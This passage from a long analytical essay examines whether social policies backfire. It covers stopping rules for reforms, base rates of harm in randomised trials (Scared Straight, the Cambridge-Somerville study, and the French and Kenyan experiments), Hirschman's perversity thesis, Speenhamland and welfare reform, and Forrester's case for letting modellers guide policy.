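A defender of a failing policy can always say that the benefits are still on their way. The capability trap makes this excuse easier, because any disappointment can be blamed on giving up too soon or investing too little. In the MIT model, spending $5 million a year for five years was not enough to rescue the maintenance department without more renovation, but spending at least $15 million a year until 2030 would have been. Someone could use the same argument to defend tripling the budget of a useless programme.

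An early loss is evidence for a policy only if sound policies are more likely to produce one than unsound policies are. Suppose half of all reforms are sound, and 90 per cent of both kinds begin with a loss. A reform that begins with a loss then still has a 50 per cent chance of being sound. Now suppose breakdowns fall within six months under 80 per cent of sound reforms but only 20 per cent of unsound ones. If breakdowns fall, the chance that the reform is sound rises to 80 per cent, and if they don't, it drops to 20 per cent.

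Before a policy starts, its defender should therefore say what ought to improve first and what result would count as failure. For the 16-hour reform in the earlier example, these commitments might look like this.

| Stated in advance | The 16-hour reform |
| --- | --- |
| Mechanism | Upkeep builds capability faster than it decays, so each production hour yields more |
| Intermediate indicator | Output per production hour rises by 2% a month |
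| Depth and duration of the loss | Weekly output falls from 77 to 46, overtakes the no-change path after 13 months and regains 77 after 26 |
| Stopping rule | End the reform if output per production hour has risen by less than 6% after six months |

The indicator is useful because it should improve from the first month, while total output is still far below its old level. The 6 per cent threshold corresponds to a rise of about 1 per cent a month. At that rate output would take 51 months to return to 77, and the firm might run out of money first. A firm with larger reserves could reasonably set a lower threshold.

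Analog set the goals in its five-year plan in a similar way, using the half-lives of defects. Schneiderman had found that defects in a steadily improving process tend to fall by a constant percentage each month, so the time they take to halve is also constant. If each round of improvement removes 5 per cent of defects and a team completes two rounds a month, defects fall by about 10 per cent a month and halve in about seven months. Half-lives ranged from a few months for a single machine to a few years for product development. Analog compared each division's results with its goals.

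Analog could also have anticipated the trouble from the half-lives, which implied that its factories would improve years before its product development did. It could not have learned from targets for defects and delivery that it would have too little work for its staff. A defender therefore also needs to forecast the policy's effects on the rest of the organisation, including the people whose work it makes unnecessary.

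Preparing people for the loss can make them just as patient with a programme that isn't working. The game helped Lima's managers to tolerate a 30 per cent rise in costs, but its designers had built the eventual recovery into the rules, so players learned to expect one. The decision to continue should depend on indicators that the programme's supporters can't easily adjust. A broken pump at a refinery is much harder to hide than an unfinished design at the carmaker, which engineers could report as complete.

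## How often do social programmes backfire?

The example at the end of the previous section assumed that half of all reforms are sound. Researchers have now evaluated enough real programmes to replace that assumption with a count, at least for the kinds of programme they can test. The most reliable evaluations are randomised trials, in which researchers choose participants by lot and compare them with those not chosen.

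The best-known answer comes from the American sociologist Rossi (1987), who proposed in *The Iron Law of Evaluation and Other Metallic Rules* an "iron law" that the expected net effect of any large social programme is zero. An average of zero could mean that every programme does nothing, or that half do good and half do equal harm, so the law is little help in estimating how often programmes backfire. *Program Evaluation's Path to Greater Policy Relevance* describes it as a humorous overstatement, and Rossi admitted in *Iron Law Reconsidered* that people had often misused it, to his considerable embarrassment.

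### Counting the results

The Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, an American non-profit, reviewed the trials that the US Department of Education's research institute had commissioned. Its *Randomized Controlled Trials Commissioned by the Institute of Education Sciences Since 2002* (2013) covers 90 curricula, software packages, teacher training schemes and other interventions. Eleven had positive effects, and 79 had weak or no effects. Of the 77 whose trials had no major flaws, 7 had positive effects. The Coalition did not count harmful effects separately, so any backfires are among the 79.

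The Coalition's former leaders later set up the website Straight Talk on Evidence as a team at the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures (Arnold Ventures, *About this Site*). The site reviews 13 large trials of established federal programmes, such as Head Start preschools and the Job Corps training scheme. Eleven found either no significant benefit on the main outcomes or a small one that soon faded. More recently, the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy (2025) reported that a major trial of federally funded home visits to at-risk families with young children had found negligible effects after five to seven years.

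These reviews show that success is uncommon, but not how many of the disappointing programmes did harm. Two larger collections report harmful effects separately. Both call an effect harmful if participants did worse than the comparison group by a statistically significant margin, meaning a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, examined 141 trials with 1.2 million pupils. They chose trials from two funders, one British and one American, that publish every result, so the sample includes the failures. The average programme raised attainment by 0.06 standard deviations. According to Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes*, an effect of this size gives a random pupil from the programme a 51.7 per cent chance of outscoring a random pupil outside it.

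In *When crime prevention harms*, Welsh and Rocque (2014) gathered 574 studies of programmes meant to stop individuals from offending. They drew these from 15 systematic reviews, which search for unpublished as well as published work, and counted 645 separate effects on crime.

*Half Century of Randomized Experiments on Crime and Justice* (Farrington and Welsh, 2006) surveys 122 criminal justice trials with at least 100 participants each. The estimated effect was in the desired direction in 77 of them, but it was statistically significant in only 29. Stevenson (2023) drew on this survey in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*.

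| Collection | What it counts | Significantly helpful | No significant effect | Significantly harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lortie-Forgues and Inglis | 141 education trials | 32 (23%) | 105 (74%) | 4 (3%) |
| Welsh and Rocque | 645 effects on crime | 232 (36%) | 391 (61%) | 22 (3%) |
| Stevenson | 122 criminal justice trials | 29 (24%) | 93 (76%), including any harmful ones | – |
| Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy | 90 education interventions | 11 (12%) | 79 (88%), including any harmful ones | – |

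A null result in these trials doesn't always mean that a programme is useless. *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, from the Education Endowment Foundation, a British funder, points out that the foundation's trials usually compare a programme with whatever schools already do, so a null result may mean that both worked equally well. Stevenson notes that in the main trial of Head Start, about a third of the comparison group went to another preschool. For the same reason, some of the harmful results in the table mean that a programme did worse than the usual service, not necessarily worse than no service.

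Even when a programme succeeds in one trial, later trials often fail to repeat the result. Stevenson describes a trial in Minneapolis in which arresting people accused of domestic violence led to far fewer repeat incidents than giving them advice and ordering them to leave. States cited it in support of mandatory arrest laws. The federal government then paid for six more trials, and only one found a significant benefit. City summer jobs for teenagers are a rare exception. Trials in several cities found that they reduced young people's involvement in crime, although they did not raise later earnings.

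### A different measure of success

Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, compared 133 US policy changes from the past half-century, including changes to taxes and social insurance that no trial could test. For each one they estimated the marginal value of public funds:

Marginal value = what the policy is worth to its recipients / its net cost to the government

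Suppose a training scheme costs the government $100 per person and is worth $120 to the trainee, who later pays $40 more in tax. The net cost is $60, so the scheme's marginal value is $120 divided by $60, or 2. If the extra tax were $100 instead, the scheme would cost the government nothing in the long run.

Many policies that invested in the health and education of poor children paid for themselves in this way. Policies for adults generally had values between 0.5 and 2. At 0.5, the government spends two dollars for every dollar of benefit, but the recipients still gain. The method therefore measures value for money, not how often policies backfire.

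These results look much better than the counts of trials, partly because Hendren and Sprung-Keyser include long-term effects on tax revenue and benefit payments, and partly because they add up modest gains that a trial might record as null. They also rely on existing studies, so their results leave out policies that researchers never evaluated well.

### How many of the backfires are chance?

Researchers usually call a trial's result significant if a programme with no effect would produce one at least as extreme in no more than 5 per cent of trials. Among 200 trials of programmes that do nothing, about 10 will therefore have significant results by chance, with about 5 suggesting benefit and 5 suggesting harm.

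By the same reasoning, 141 education trials of useless programmes would produce between three and four harmful results. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis found four. Chance would also produce three or four helpful results, but they found 32. The trials are thus good evidence that some educational programmes work, and very weak evidence that any of them backfire. (If most of the programmes did slightly more good than nothing, chance would produce fewer harmful results, and one or two of the four might be real.)

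Welsh and Rocque found 22 harmful effects in the crime studies. Chance alone could explain about 16 of them if no programme had any effect, or about 10 if the 232 helpful results were all real. Some of the rest may come from how researchers chose the comparison groups, because Welsh and Rocque classified only 3 of the 22 studies as randomised experiments. For example, if judges sent the most troubled offenders to a drug court, its graduates might reoffend more often than other offenders even if the court had helped them.

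The true rate of harm could also be higher. Fifteen of the 22 studies that found harm were dissertations or government reports that no journal had published, and reviewers may never have seen others like them. Many trials are also too small to detect minor harm. The education trials had on average only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, whether good or bad.

Trials are more likely to detect large backfires. The average education trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.21 standard deviations, which is close to what American pupils gain in reading between the fifth and sixth grades. A trial would usually have detected a loss of most of a year's progress, so programmes that do this much harm must be rare among those the two funders tested.

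### Scared Straight

Scared Straight programmes take teenagers into adult prisons to frighten them away from crime. In the best-known version, at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey, men serving long sentences described prison life in brutal terms.

Of the seven studies of such visits that Welsh and Rocque list, five found no significant effect and two found significant harm. In a Michigan trial of 60 boys, 43 per cent of those who toured a reformatory got into further trouble with the law, compared with 17 per cent of those who did not. In a New Jersey study of 82 young people, 41 per cent of the visitors committed new offences, compared with 11 per cent of the others.

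Both trials were small, and small trials that reach significance tend to exaggerate an effect. But if the visits did nothing, the chance of finding significant harm in at least two of seven trials would be only about 1 per cent. That figure is a little too low, because Scared Straight is famous because of its bad results. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues pooled all seven trials instead of relying on the two worst, and found that the visits raised the odds of a new offence by about 68 per cent. If half of the young people would have offended without a visit, about 63 per cent would have done so after one.

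### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study was a far more generous programme. From 1939, counsellors in two Massachusetts cities befriended boys, visited their families about twice a month, and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps. The study included 506 boys in 253 matched pairs, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair received help, which lasted five years on average.

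The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men thirty years after the programme ended and published the results in 1978. Two-thirds of those who had received help said it had done them good, but the records did not support this. Almost equal numbers in the two groups had been in trouble with the law, but among those who had, 78 per cent of the men from the programme had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67 per cent of the others. The men from the programme were also more likely to show signs of alcoholism and serious mental illness, and those who had died had died younger.

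McCord made 57 comparisons, and seven showed significant harm. Chance alone would produce one or two, so luck is unlikely to explain all seven. But the harm may not have lasted in every respect. Brandon Welsh, Steven Zane and colleagues followed the men until most had died, and in 2019 reported no difference in mortality between the two groups.

McCord thought the most likely cause was deviancy training, in which young people encourage one another's bad behaviour. She later found the harm concentrated among boys whom the programme had sent to summer camp more than once. The same explanation could apply to Scared Straight, where delinquents also met in groups. But Welsh and Rocque point out that many successful programmes for young offenders also work in groups. Critics also argue that a few hours with other delinquents add little to the influence of the friends these boys see every day. Other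 researchers blame the stigma of being picked out as a delinquent.

Whatever the cause, both programmes harmed people through a side effect of the help itself, the S in the earlier algebra. Neither involved newcomers, rising taxes or a shortage of land. They are therefore good evidence that kind or sensible-looking programmes can backfire, but not that the workings of a city or economy make them backfire.

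### What trials leave out

Most trials are short and involve few people, so they are poorly suited to finding the harm that concerned Forrester. Welsh and Rocque say that follow-ups of 6 or 12 months are the norm in crime prevention, but Forrester expected some policies to do harm only after ten years. McCord would have missed much of the harm in Massachusetts if she had ended her follow-up after a year.

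A small trial also leaves the wider system almost unchanged. If a city of a million people trains 200 of them, wages, rents, taxes and migration stay practically the same, and comparing the trainees with the control group can't reveal a slight change that affects both. Stevenson gives the example of a housing voucher that lets a poor family move to a rich neighbourhood. A trial can show what happens to the families who move, but if thousands of families used the vouchers, the neighbourhood would change.

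This limits how far null results support Forrester. If training 200 people has no effect on their employment, migration into the city cannot be the reason. Either the training taught them little, or something in their own lives undid its effect. Stevenson writes of "stabilizers", forces that return people to the path they were on, like an orange that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. The image resembles a balancing loop, but she says it restates her findings and does not explain them.

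Weak results are also common where no such loop is plausible. The Coalition cites a report that 80 to 90 per cent of about 13,000 trials of new products and strategies at Google and Microsoft found no significant effect. It also cites medical reviews in which larger trials overturned at least half of the promising early results. The simplest explanation is that most new ideas are not much better than what people already do.

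The choice of which programmes to evaluate may bias the measured rate of harm in either direction. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve an experiment that makes people appreciably worse off, so trials exclude some of the most dangerous ideas. But officials evaluate only programmes that are likely to fail, Rossi suggested, because nobody needs a trial of one that obviously works. For example, a scheme that pays employers to hire people will almost automatically raise employment while it lasts, so researchers usually ask whether the gain persists afterwards.

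### Experiments on whole towns and villages

Researchers can measure some wider effects by varying the share of people in a place who receive a programme. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) did this in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, with a scheme that helped young, educated job seekers in France find work. They divided the participating areas into 235 local labour markets and randomly chose whether the scheme would help none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible job seekers in each. They then randomly chose which individuals to help.

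Invented figures show why both draws matter. Suppose that half of the eligible people in a town receive help.

| Eligible job seekers | Share who find a stable job |
| --- | --- |
| Helped, in a town with the scheme | 24% |
| Not helped, in the same town | 20% |
| In a town without the scheme | 22% |

An ordinary trial would compare the first two rows and show a gain of 4 percentage points. But the people who received no help did worse than they would have in a town without the scheme, because those who received help got to the jobs first. The average is 22 per cent in both towns, so the scheme affected who found work but did not increase the total number who did.

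In the French scheme, people who received help were significantly more likely to have a stable job after eight months, but Crépon and colleagues found that the advantage was temporary and came partly at the expense of others. The displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. The scheme had very little net benefit. This is strong evidence of an offset that most trials would miss, though not of backfire. It also supports Forrester's view that helping people to compete for jobs does little if the number of jobs stays the same.

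A cash programme in Kenya had the opposite kind of wider effect. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied a charity that gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. They randomly chose which of 653 villages received the money and randomly varied how many villages in each area did. The payments came to over 15 per cent of the local economy's annual output, enough to affect prices and wages.

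Recipients spent much of the money locally, which raised the income of businesses and their workers, and households that had received nothing also spent more. Prices hardly moved, although someone who expected feedback to cancel the benefit might have predicted that shops would raise them and leave recipients' neighbours poorer. Each dollar given added about $2.50 to the local economy. Here the wider system amplified the benefit, so a trial that compared recipients only with their neighbours would have underestimated the programme's effect. The same might not happen in a town where shops and workshops were already at full capacity.

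Another common prediction is that policing one area will simply move offenders to another nearby. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places, such as extra patrols or improvements to run-down areas. Most of the measures reduced crime by a modest to moderate amount and did not push much of it into nearby areas. Stevenson is more cautious about extra patrols and considers the research on their spillovers and long-term effects inconsistent.

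### Do the rates apply to large policies?

When researchers test social programmes in trials, by far the most common result is no significant effect. Between an eighth and a third of the programmes show a significant benefit, and about 3 per cent show significant harm, though some of those harmful results are due to chance. These findings fit well with Forrester's claim that programmes often achieve little, but not with his claim that they often cause the reverse of what people want.

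These rates would change the calculation in the previous section. If only a quarter of reforms are sound, instead of half, an early fall in breakdowns raises the chance that a reform is sound to 57 per cent, not 80. A manager should therefore demand better evidence before continuing. But since most unsound programmes do nothing rather than harm, continuing one too long usually just wastes money and time.

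The 3 per cent figure should not be used for a national housing law or a welfare reform. Such policies are large enough to change prices and lead people to move, and the experiments in France and Kenya show that these responses can cancel a benefit or enlarge it. Governments also cannot test such policies on a small scale first. Stevenson writes that a pilot would leave most of the system as it was, so predictions about systemic reform depend on contested theories.

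Hendren and Sprung-Keyser's collection is the closest thing to a broad sample of large policies, and it does not support the idea that they usually backfire. The cases in earlier sections are less representative because researchers tend to study policies that are already controversial. There is no reliable base rate of backfiring for large structural policies, so an official considering one has to estimate its side effects directly.

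## Is the warning of perverse effects an argument or a habit of rhetoric?

Without a reliable base rate for large reforms, people arguing about them often fall back on familiar objections. The economist Albert Hirschman described the main ones in *The Rhetoric of Reaction: Perversity, Futility, Jeopardy* (1991) and counted Forrester among those who had used them.

### Three objections to reform

The perversity thesis is the claim that a reform will worsen the problem it targets. The futility thesis is the claim that it will change nothing important. The jeopardy thesis is the claim that a reform, however desirable in itself, will endanger something people have already achieved. Friedrich Hayek, for example, argued that a growing state would destroy liberty.

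*Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988), a lecture that became the book's chapter on perversity, suggests why the first objection is so popular. When most people approve of a reform's goal, opponents gain little by attacking that goal, so they do better to endorse it and argue that the reform will defeat it.

His earliest example is Edmund Burke, who predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution's promise of equality and rights would end in oligarchy. Later writers turned this forecast into a general law. After Napoleon's fall, the German economist Adam Müller wrote that people who try to break their chains without religion always sink into deeper slavery. As European countries extended the right to vote, Gustave Le Bon argued in 1895 that laws passed to protect liberty and equality would gradually hand power to bureaucrats.

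The third group of examples concerns help for the poor. Critics of the English Poor Laws, under which parishes taxed residents to support the needy, said that relief encouraged idleness and so created poverty. In *Losing Ground* (1984), the American writer Charles Murray made the same case against modern welfare: "We tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead."

The sociologist Robert Merton had treated the subject more evenly in a 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action. He gave several reasons why people fail to foresee results, including ignorance, habit and interests so urgent that they look no further. He also pointed out that unforeseen results can be welcome. One of his examples was Marx's forecast that workers would become steadily poorer. The forecast encouraged workers to organise, and their unions slowed that decline.

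Hirschman called the perverse effect a special and extreme case of unintended consequences. Some policies have hardly any side effects. For example, people don't blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit. More often, a side effect removes part of the gain. Seat belts may make some drivers careless, but he thought they were unlikely to increase total deaths.

He also argued that officials make policy in small, repeated steps, so they have a good chance of noticing a perverse effect and correcting it. This is reasonable for harm that appears within a year or two, but it is a weaker answer to Forrester, who thought the worst effects came decades later, when nobody would connect them with their cause.

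### Hirschman on Forrester

Hirschman called Forrester's 1971 paper one of the early general attacks on American social welfare policy. He thought the old argument against the Poor Laws needed "some special, sophisticated attire" before respectable people would listen to it again, and that Forrester's computer models provided it. He described the paper as a good example of what the French call "intellectual terrorism", because Forrester began by telling readers that they had little chance of understanding how society works.

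Hirschman quotes Forrester's sentence that programmes "at times" cause the reverse of the desired results. Hirschman's own summary is that "any human attempt to improve society only makes matters worse!" He compares Forrester's feedback loops to the vengeful Providence that Joseph de Maistre, an opponent of the French Revolution, believed was punishing the revolutionaries. In the 1991 book, Hirschman adds that without its technical language, Forrester's paper simply reflects the disappointment that followed Lyndon Johnson's Great Society, the American social programmes of the 1960s.

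The summary is unfair, since "at times" does not mean "any". Forrester wrote that the proper use of models could lead to "far better systems, laws, and programs", and he had his own plan for reviving a city. Hirschman also does not examine the city model, because he was studying the form of such arguments rather than their substance.

His complaint about intimidation is fairer. Forrester claimed that almost anyone could understand the language of a computer model, but he also wrote that few people were skilled at building one. A legislator who doubted the results would have had trouble challenging them.

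Thomas Malthus, the English economist who opposed the Poor Laws, is a closer predecessor of Forrester than Maistre is. Malthus argued that relief lets poor people marry earlier and have more children, until there is again too little food. Forrester's account of migration has the same form, with newcomers to the city in place of extra children.

But Forrester also applied the argument to the whole country. He wrote that relieving hunger, crowding and disease also reduces concern about population growth, so population rises until the pressures return. His model of a single city cannot support this claim. Birth rates have since fallen in most countries as people have become richer, which is the opposite of what the argument requires.

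### Can a reform be both futile and perverse?

The perversity and futility theses imply different things about how strongly society responds to policy. The response must be strong if building homes can ruin a city, but slight if reforms leave everything as it was. Hirschman notes that it is difficult to make both claims about the same reform, so they usually come from different critics.

Forrester argued both futility and perversity in one paper. He wrote that the four urban programmes he tested ranged "from ineffective to harmful". He argued futility in his account of migration, in which any improvement soon disappears, and perversity in his account of surplus housing, which draws poor people to a place without jobs.

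Both arguments can be true of different outcomes, such as crowding and jobs, but they weaken each other when applied to the same outcome. In the earlier algebra, a policy with a benefit of 10 and a side effect of 12 settled at −1. With a balancing loop nine times as strong, it would settle at −0.2. A loop strong enough to cancel nearly all of a reform's benefit would also cancel nearly all of its harm. Someone who thinks society resists change too strongly for reform to improve it should therefore expect failed reforms to do little damage.

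Claiming both that a policy will have no effect and that it will do harm also makes a theory harder to refute, because either result seems to confirm it. Forrester could explain early gains too, as short-run benefits that precede long-run damage, so only a lasting improvement would count against his theory.

Critics also tend to call a reform futile when its effect is merely small. In *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, Sunstein (2022) gives the example of an anti-smoking measure that prevents 1,000 of the roughly 480,000 premature deaths that smoking causes in the United States each year. That is about 0.2 per cent of the deaths, but at the $10 million he assumes for each life, preventing them is worth $10 billion a year. Sunstein also points out that Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules found futility, not perversity, though economists often cite it for the idea that such rules make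 people drive more dangerously.

### Welfare law in 1834 and 1996

Block and Somers (2005) argue in *From poverty to perversity* that the perversity thesis helped to overturn two welfare systems. England's New Poor Law of 1834 aimed to replace most other relief with the workhouse, and the American welfare law of 1996 ended poor families' entitlement to assistance. Campaigners in both countries blamed poverty on welfare's effects on poor people's behaviour. Block and Somers say that this reasoning can survive evidence against it because its supporters treat visible causes of poverty as appearances that hide the real one.

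In May 1795, the leading landowners of Berkshire met at Speenhamland and agreed to supplement labourers' incomes according to the price of bread and the size of their families. In 1834, a Royal Commission blamed such relief for idleness, early marriage and falling wages, but its evidence was poor. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers, 2003) reports that the Commission relied mainly on hundreds of stories from parish officials, most of them clergy. The investigators hardly ever questioned people who received relief.

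Parishes also gave help in very different ways, and few used the Speenhamland bread scale. Many supported farm workers only in winter, when there was little work on the land. Officials in a small parish knew who was hiring and could refuse anyone who was avoiding work, so this kind of relief probably discouraged few people from taking a job. Block and Somers attribute rural poverty in the south mainly to the loss of industry to the north and an economic slump after 1815. They think relief made the poverty less severe.

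Some opponents of capitalism also believed that relief had made labourers poorer, but they blamed employers. Suppose a farmer pays eight shillings a week and the parish adds four. The farmer can cut the wage to seven shillings and leave the parish to add five. Marx and Engels described this mechanism, drawing on the Commission's report. Block and Somers reply that farmers competed for good workers, who could often walk to a better-paid job in the next parish. Because left and right both relied on the same flawed investigation, their agreement is weak evidence that relief did harm.

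Speenhamland still influenced American politics in the twentieth century. When Richard Nixon's administration was planning a minimum income for poor families, the White House aide Martin Anderson circulated a memo warning that Speenhamland's income floor had become a ceiling. Nixon had the history checked. The Senate eventually rejected the plan. Anderson and other conservatives later used the same history in books against the welfare programme that Congress abolished in 1996.

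Politicians clearly heard the argument, but it is hard to say how many votes it changed, because both laws had other causes. In England, for example, relief spending per head had more than doubled between 1749 and 1801. The argument does not always win, either. Hirschman thinks the cruelty of the workhouses discredited it for decades, which may help explain why later British welfare laws met fairly little resistance.

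Block and Somers themselves make a weak futility argument. UC Davis' *Sociologists Say Malthus Shapes Welfare Policy Today* reports that they were not surprised that American poverty was still rising after almost a decade of attempts to change poor people's behaviour. To show that the 1996 welfare law had failed, they would need to estimate what poverty would have been without it.

### A familiar argument can be right

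Repetition alone cannot create a presumption that a warning is frequently faulty, because people may keep repeating it when others keep making the same mistake. Hirschman accepted that perverse effects sometimes occur, but he hoped to create such a presumption by showing how often people had warned of them.

Suppose that 5 out of 100 reforms backfire. If opponents warn about all 100, a legislator learns nothing from their warning, and the chance that any given reform will backfire is still 5 per cent. If they warn about only 20, including 4 of the 5 that backfire, a reform they warn about has a 20 per cent chance of backfiring. A legislator should therefore ask whether the opponents have ever said that a reform they disliked would work.

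Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion in his review of the book's argument three decades later. He thinks people readily believe that a reform will fail if they want it to fail, and he recommends testing each claim instead of debating what type of argument it is. He considers real backfires rare but accepts that they happen. The perversity claim about Scared Straight, discussed in the previous section, is one that survived testing.

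Hirschman tested one such claim himself. According to most local accounts, a 1936 Colombian land reform had led landowners to evict the tenants it was supposed to help. Hirschman became suspicious because conservatives and radicals both repeated this so automatically. When he examined the historical record, he concluded that the law had achieved several useful things, which is much better evidence against the claim than its popularity was.

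Reformers have stock arguments of their own, and in an article for The American Prospect, Hirschman matched one to each of the three theses. Against perversity, reformers say things are so desperate that they must act whatever the consequences. Against futility, they say history is on their side, and against jeopardy, that a new reform will strengthen earlier ones. He advised them to drop the first two arguments and to look for conflicts between reforms before their opponents found them. But these arguments can also be right. The conservative magazine Chronicles pointed out that disaster sometimes does follow when a government refuses to reform, citing Chiang Kai-shek, who failed to redistribute land in China before he lost the mainland.

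### What a sound claim needs

People can easily think of ways a policy could go wrong. When Americans were discussing whether to deduct child support directly from absent fathers' wages, a memo listed possible reactions. Fathers might press women to have abortions, take undeclared jobs, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman commented that we learn very little about how common such reactions will be by imagining them. To show that the policy would backfire, someone would have to estimate how many fathers would react in these ways and compare the harm with the extra money for children.

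A claim about pensions is an example of a better argument. According to Sunstein, the legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argued that automatically enrolling American workers in pension plans has often reduced total saving. More people join, but many accept a low default contribution, such as 3 per cent of pay, when they would otherwise have chosen a higher one.

Suppose a firm has 100 equally paid workers, and without automatic enrolment 60 of them would each save 6 per cent. Automatic enrolment brings in another 30, who each save the default 3 per cent. Total saving then falls if more than 30 of the original 60 accept the default, because each of them saves 3 percentage points less. This argument compares the policy with doing nothing, and anyone can check its mechanism and threshold. If only 10 of the 60 had accepted the default, the claim that automatic enrolment reduced total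 saving would be wrong for that firm.

A good enough comparison can show that a programme backfired even when nobody is sure why. Researchers still disagree about why prison visits increased offending, but they found the increase by comparing young people who visited with similar young people who did not. But without a known mechanism, it is hard to say which other programmes would do the same harm.

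Forrester's claim about housing meets some of these standards. It includes a mechanism and a comparison with doing nothing, but the comparison and the size of the effect both came from his model. It would be strong evidence against the claim if, over several decades, unemployment among poor residents rose no faster in cities that built a lot of low-cost housing than in similar cities that did not.

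## Does the failure of intuition justify rule by modellers?

Forrester's evidence that low-cost housing harms cities came from his own model, so a legislator who acted on it would be trusting the model and the people who built it. In his 1970 report for the Science Council of Canada, he argued that legislators should do so. He saw almost no chance of finding effective policies "only by judgment, argument, and compromise", and thought that ignoring the new methods would become "a breach of public trust".

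### The argument and its gap

The argument for letting modellers guide policy has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Voters and politicians misjudge complex social systems.
2. Formal models judge those systems more accurately.
3. Models should therefore guide policy.

The laboratory experiments described earlier support the claim about misjudgement, at least for accumulation, feedback and delay. Forrester added a story about his graduate students, who spent six weeks building a model of a new technology company. The simulated company grew strongly but had a severe crisis every five to seven years. The students spent another six weeks trying to make the crises milder, but none of their roughly fifty changes made a substantial difference. They had helped develop every part of the model, so they did not lack information about it.

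The exercise shows that people can understand every part of a model and still fail to improve its behaviour. Whether a real company would resist the same changes depends on how accurate the model is, and the students' failure is not evidence that the model is accurate.

Suppose a city council picks the best of four housing policies 40 per cent of the time. It would gain by following a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and lose by following one that is right 30 per cent of the time. The council can't tell from its own poor record which kind of model it has, and the same would be true of advice from an AI system. To find out, the council would have to compare the model's past predictions with what happened.

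Forrester proposed a different test, that a model is worth using if people have more confidence in it than in the alternatives. He wrote that a skilled modeller could easily build one that passed. But if confidence is so easy to produce, it is a poor guide to accuracy. To explain policymakers' mistakes, Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues cite research in which people gave ranges they were 90 per cent sure contained the right answer, but only 30 to 60 per cent of the ranges did. They note that experts are overconfident too, and modellers are unlikely to be an exception.

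### Who counts in Concord?

Even a perfectly accurate model would not settle whose welfare matters most. Forrester's partial answer was that existing systems perform so badly that a change can at first help everyone, in which case nobody has to choose who loses. For example, a company that adopts better inventory rules may be able to lay off fewer people without holding more stock.

This answer is of limited use for cities, because Forrester also held that every city needs some drawback to limit its population. He expected further study to show that "the only stable modes contain various kinds of discrimination", and he thought democracies were badly suited to choosing goals that favour one group over another.

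Concord, the Massachusetts town that used his theory to limit its growth, made such a choice. According to Alfeld, residents accepted narrow, poorly paved roads, congested shopping and few town services in return for good schools, woodland views and reasonable taxes. They also limited new housing, and the price of a three-bedroom house rose about sevenfold between 1970 and 1990.

Consumer prices more than tripled in those twenty years, so the real price roughly doubled. Alfeld does not compare Concord with similar towns, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the town's limits on housing.

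Alfeld, who lived in Concord during the project, thought only newcomers paid for this, but residents' grown children would have paid too if they wanted to buy a home there. The number of homes rose by a fifth while the population rose by only a tenth, because few young families could afford to move in and many older couples stayed after their children had left. By Alfeld's account, the town's population aged as a result.

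Suppose limits on building are worth $1,000 a year to each of a town's 4,000 households, but cost $5,000 a year for each of 1,000 households that would otherwise have moved in. The residents gain $4 million a year and the outsiders lose $5 million. A model could estimate both figures, but the town would still have to decide whether to count the outsiders. Kadanoff had objected that the ranking of Forrester's policies depends on what one measures. In Concord the ranking also depended on whose gains and losses one counted, and the people who would have moved there had no vote.

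### Defence methods for city problems

Forrester made his proposal when many American officials hoped that methods from defence and space programmes could solve social problems. The main method was systems analysis, which compares the costs and risks of decisions in a broad context. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the military, developed it in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Wood (2012) describes in *The Engineers and the Urban System, 1968-1974* how it spread from the Department of Defense to the Great Society programmes.

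By the end of 1967, riots had broken out in 164 American cities. In 1968, MIT founded its Urban Systems Laboratory with $800,000 from the Ford Foundation. The laboratory brought together engineers, planners, architects and social scientists to work on urban problems. They shared an IBM computer that several people could use at once from different terminals, and Forrester ran his city model on it.

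According to Wood, some of the people whose knowledge went into the model were property developers and businessmen who had helped Collins redevelop Boston. They thought the government's anti-poverty programmes held back economic growth. Other residents might have described the city differently. In 1967, when Collins was mayor, a group called Mothers for Adequate Welfare occupied a Boston welfare office to protest against long waits and insults from staff. A modeller who spent several weeks with them might have given more weight to how the city treated poor people and less to how many of them it attracted.

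Wood reads *Urban Dynamics* as implying that only experts should decide a city's future. Forrester's report to the Canadians was more moderate. He recommended starting with about four small research groups, only one of them inside the government. He also wanted schools at every level to teach the subject, because he thought democracy would need a well-informed public. He wanted cities to be free to adopt different laws, so that people could see which worked best. This arrangement is closer to a profession that advises the public than to rule by experts. But Forrester also thought full training would take as much preparation as a transplant surgeon's. Most citizens would have trouble checking the advice of people with that much training.

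In practice, politicians decided which experts to listen to. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, President Nixon's adviser on urban affairs, circulated *Urban Dynamics* in the White House and asked Forrester to talk to his staff. Wood suspects that Moynihan cared more about Forrester's conclusions than about how he had reached them, since the administration was looking for arguments against the Great Society. Meanwhile, James Hester, a researcher at Forrester's laboratory, reported that his own work invalidated Forrester's specific policy conclusions.

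The laboratory closed in 1974 when its funding ran out. Its director, Charles Miller, said there was room for experts but that these were "not the kinds of problems that will be solved by the experts".

### Hoos and Lee

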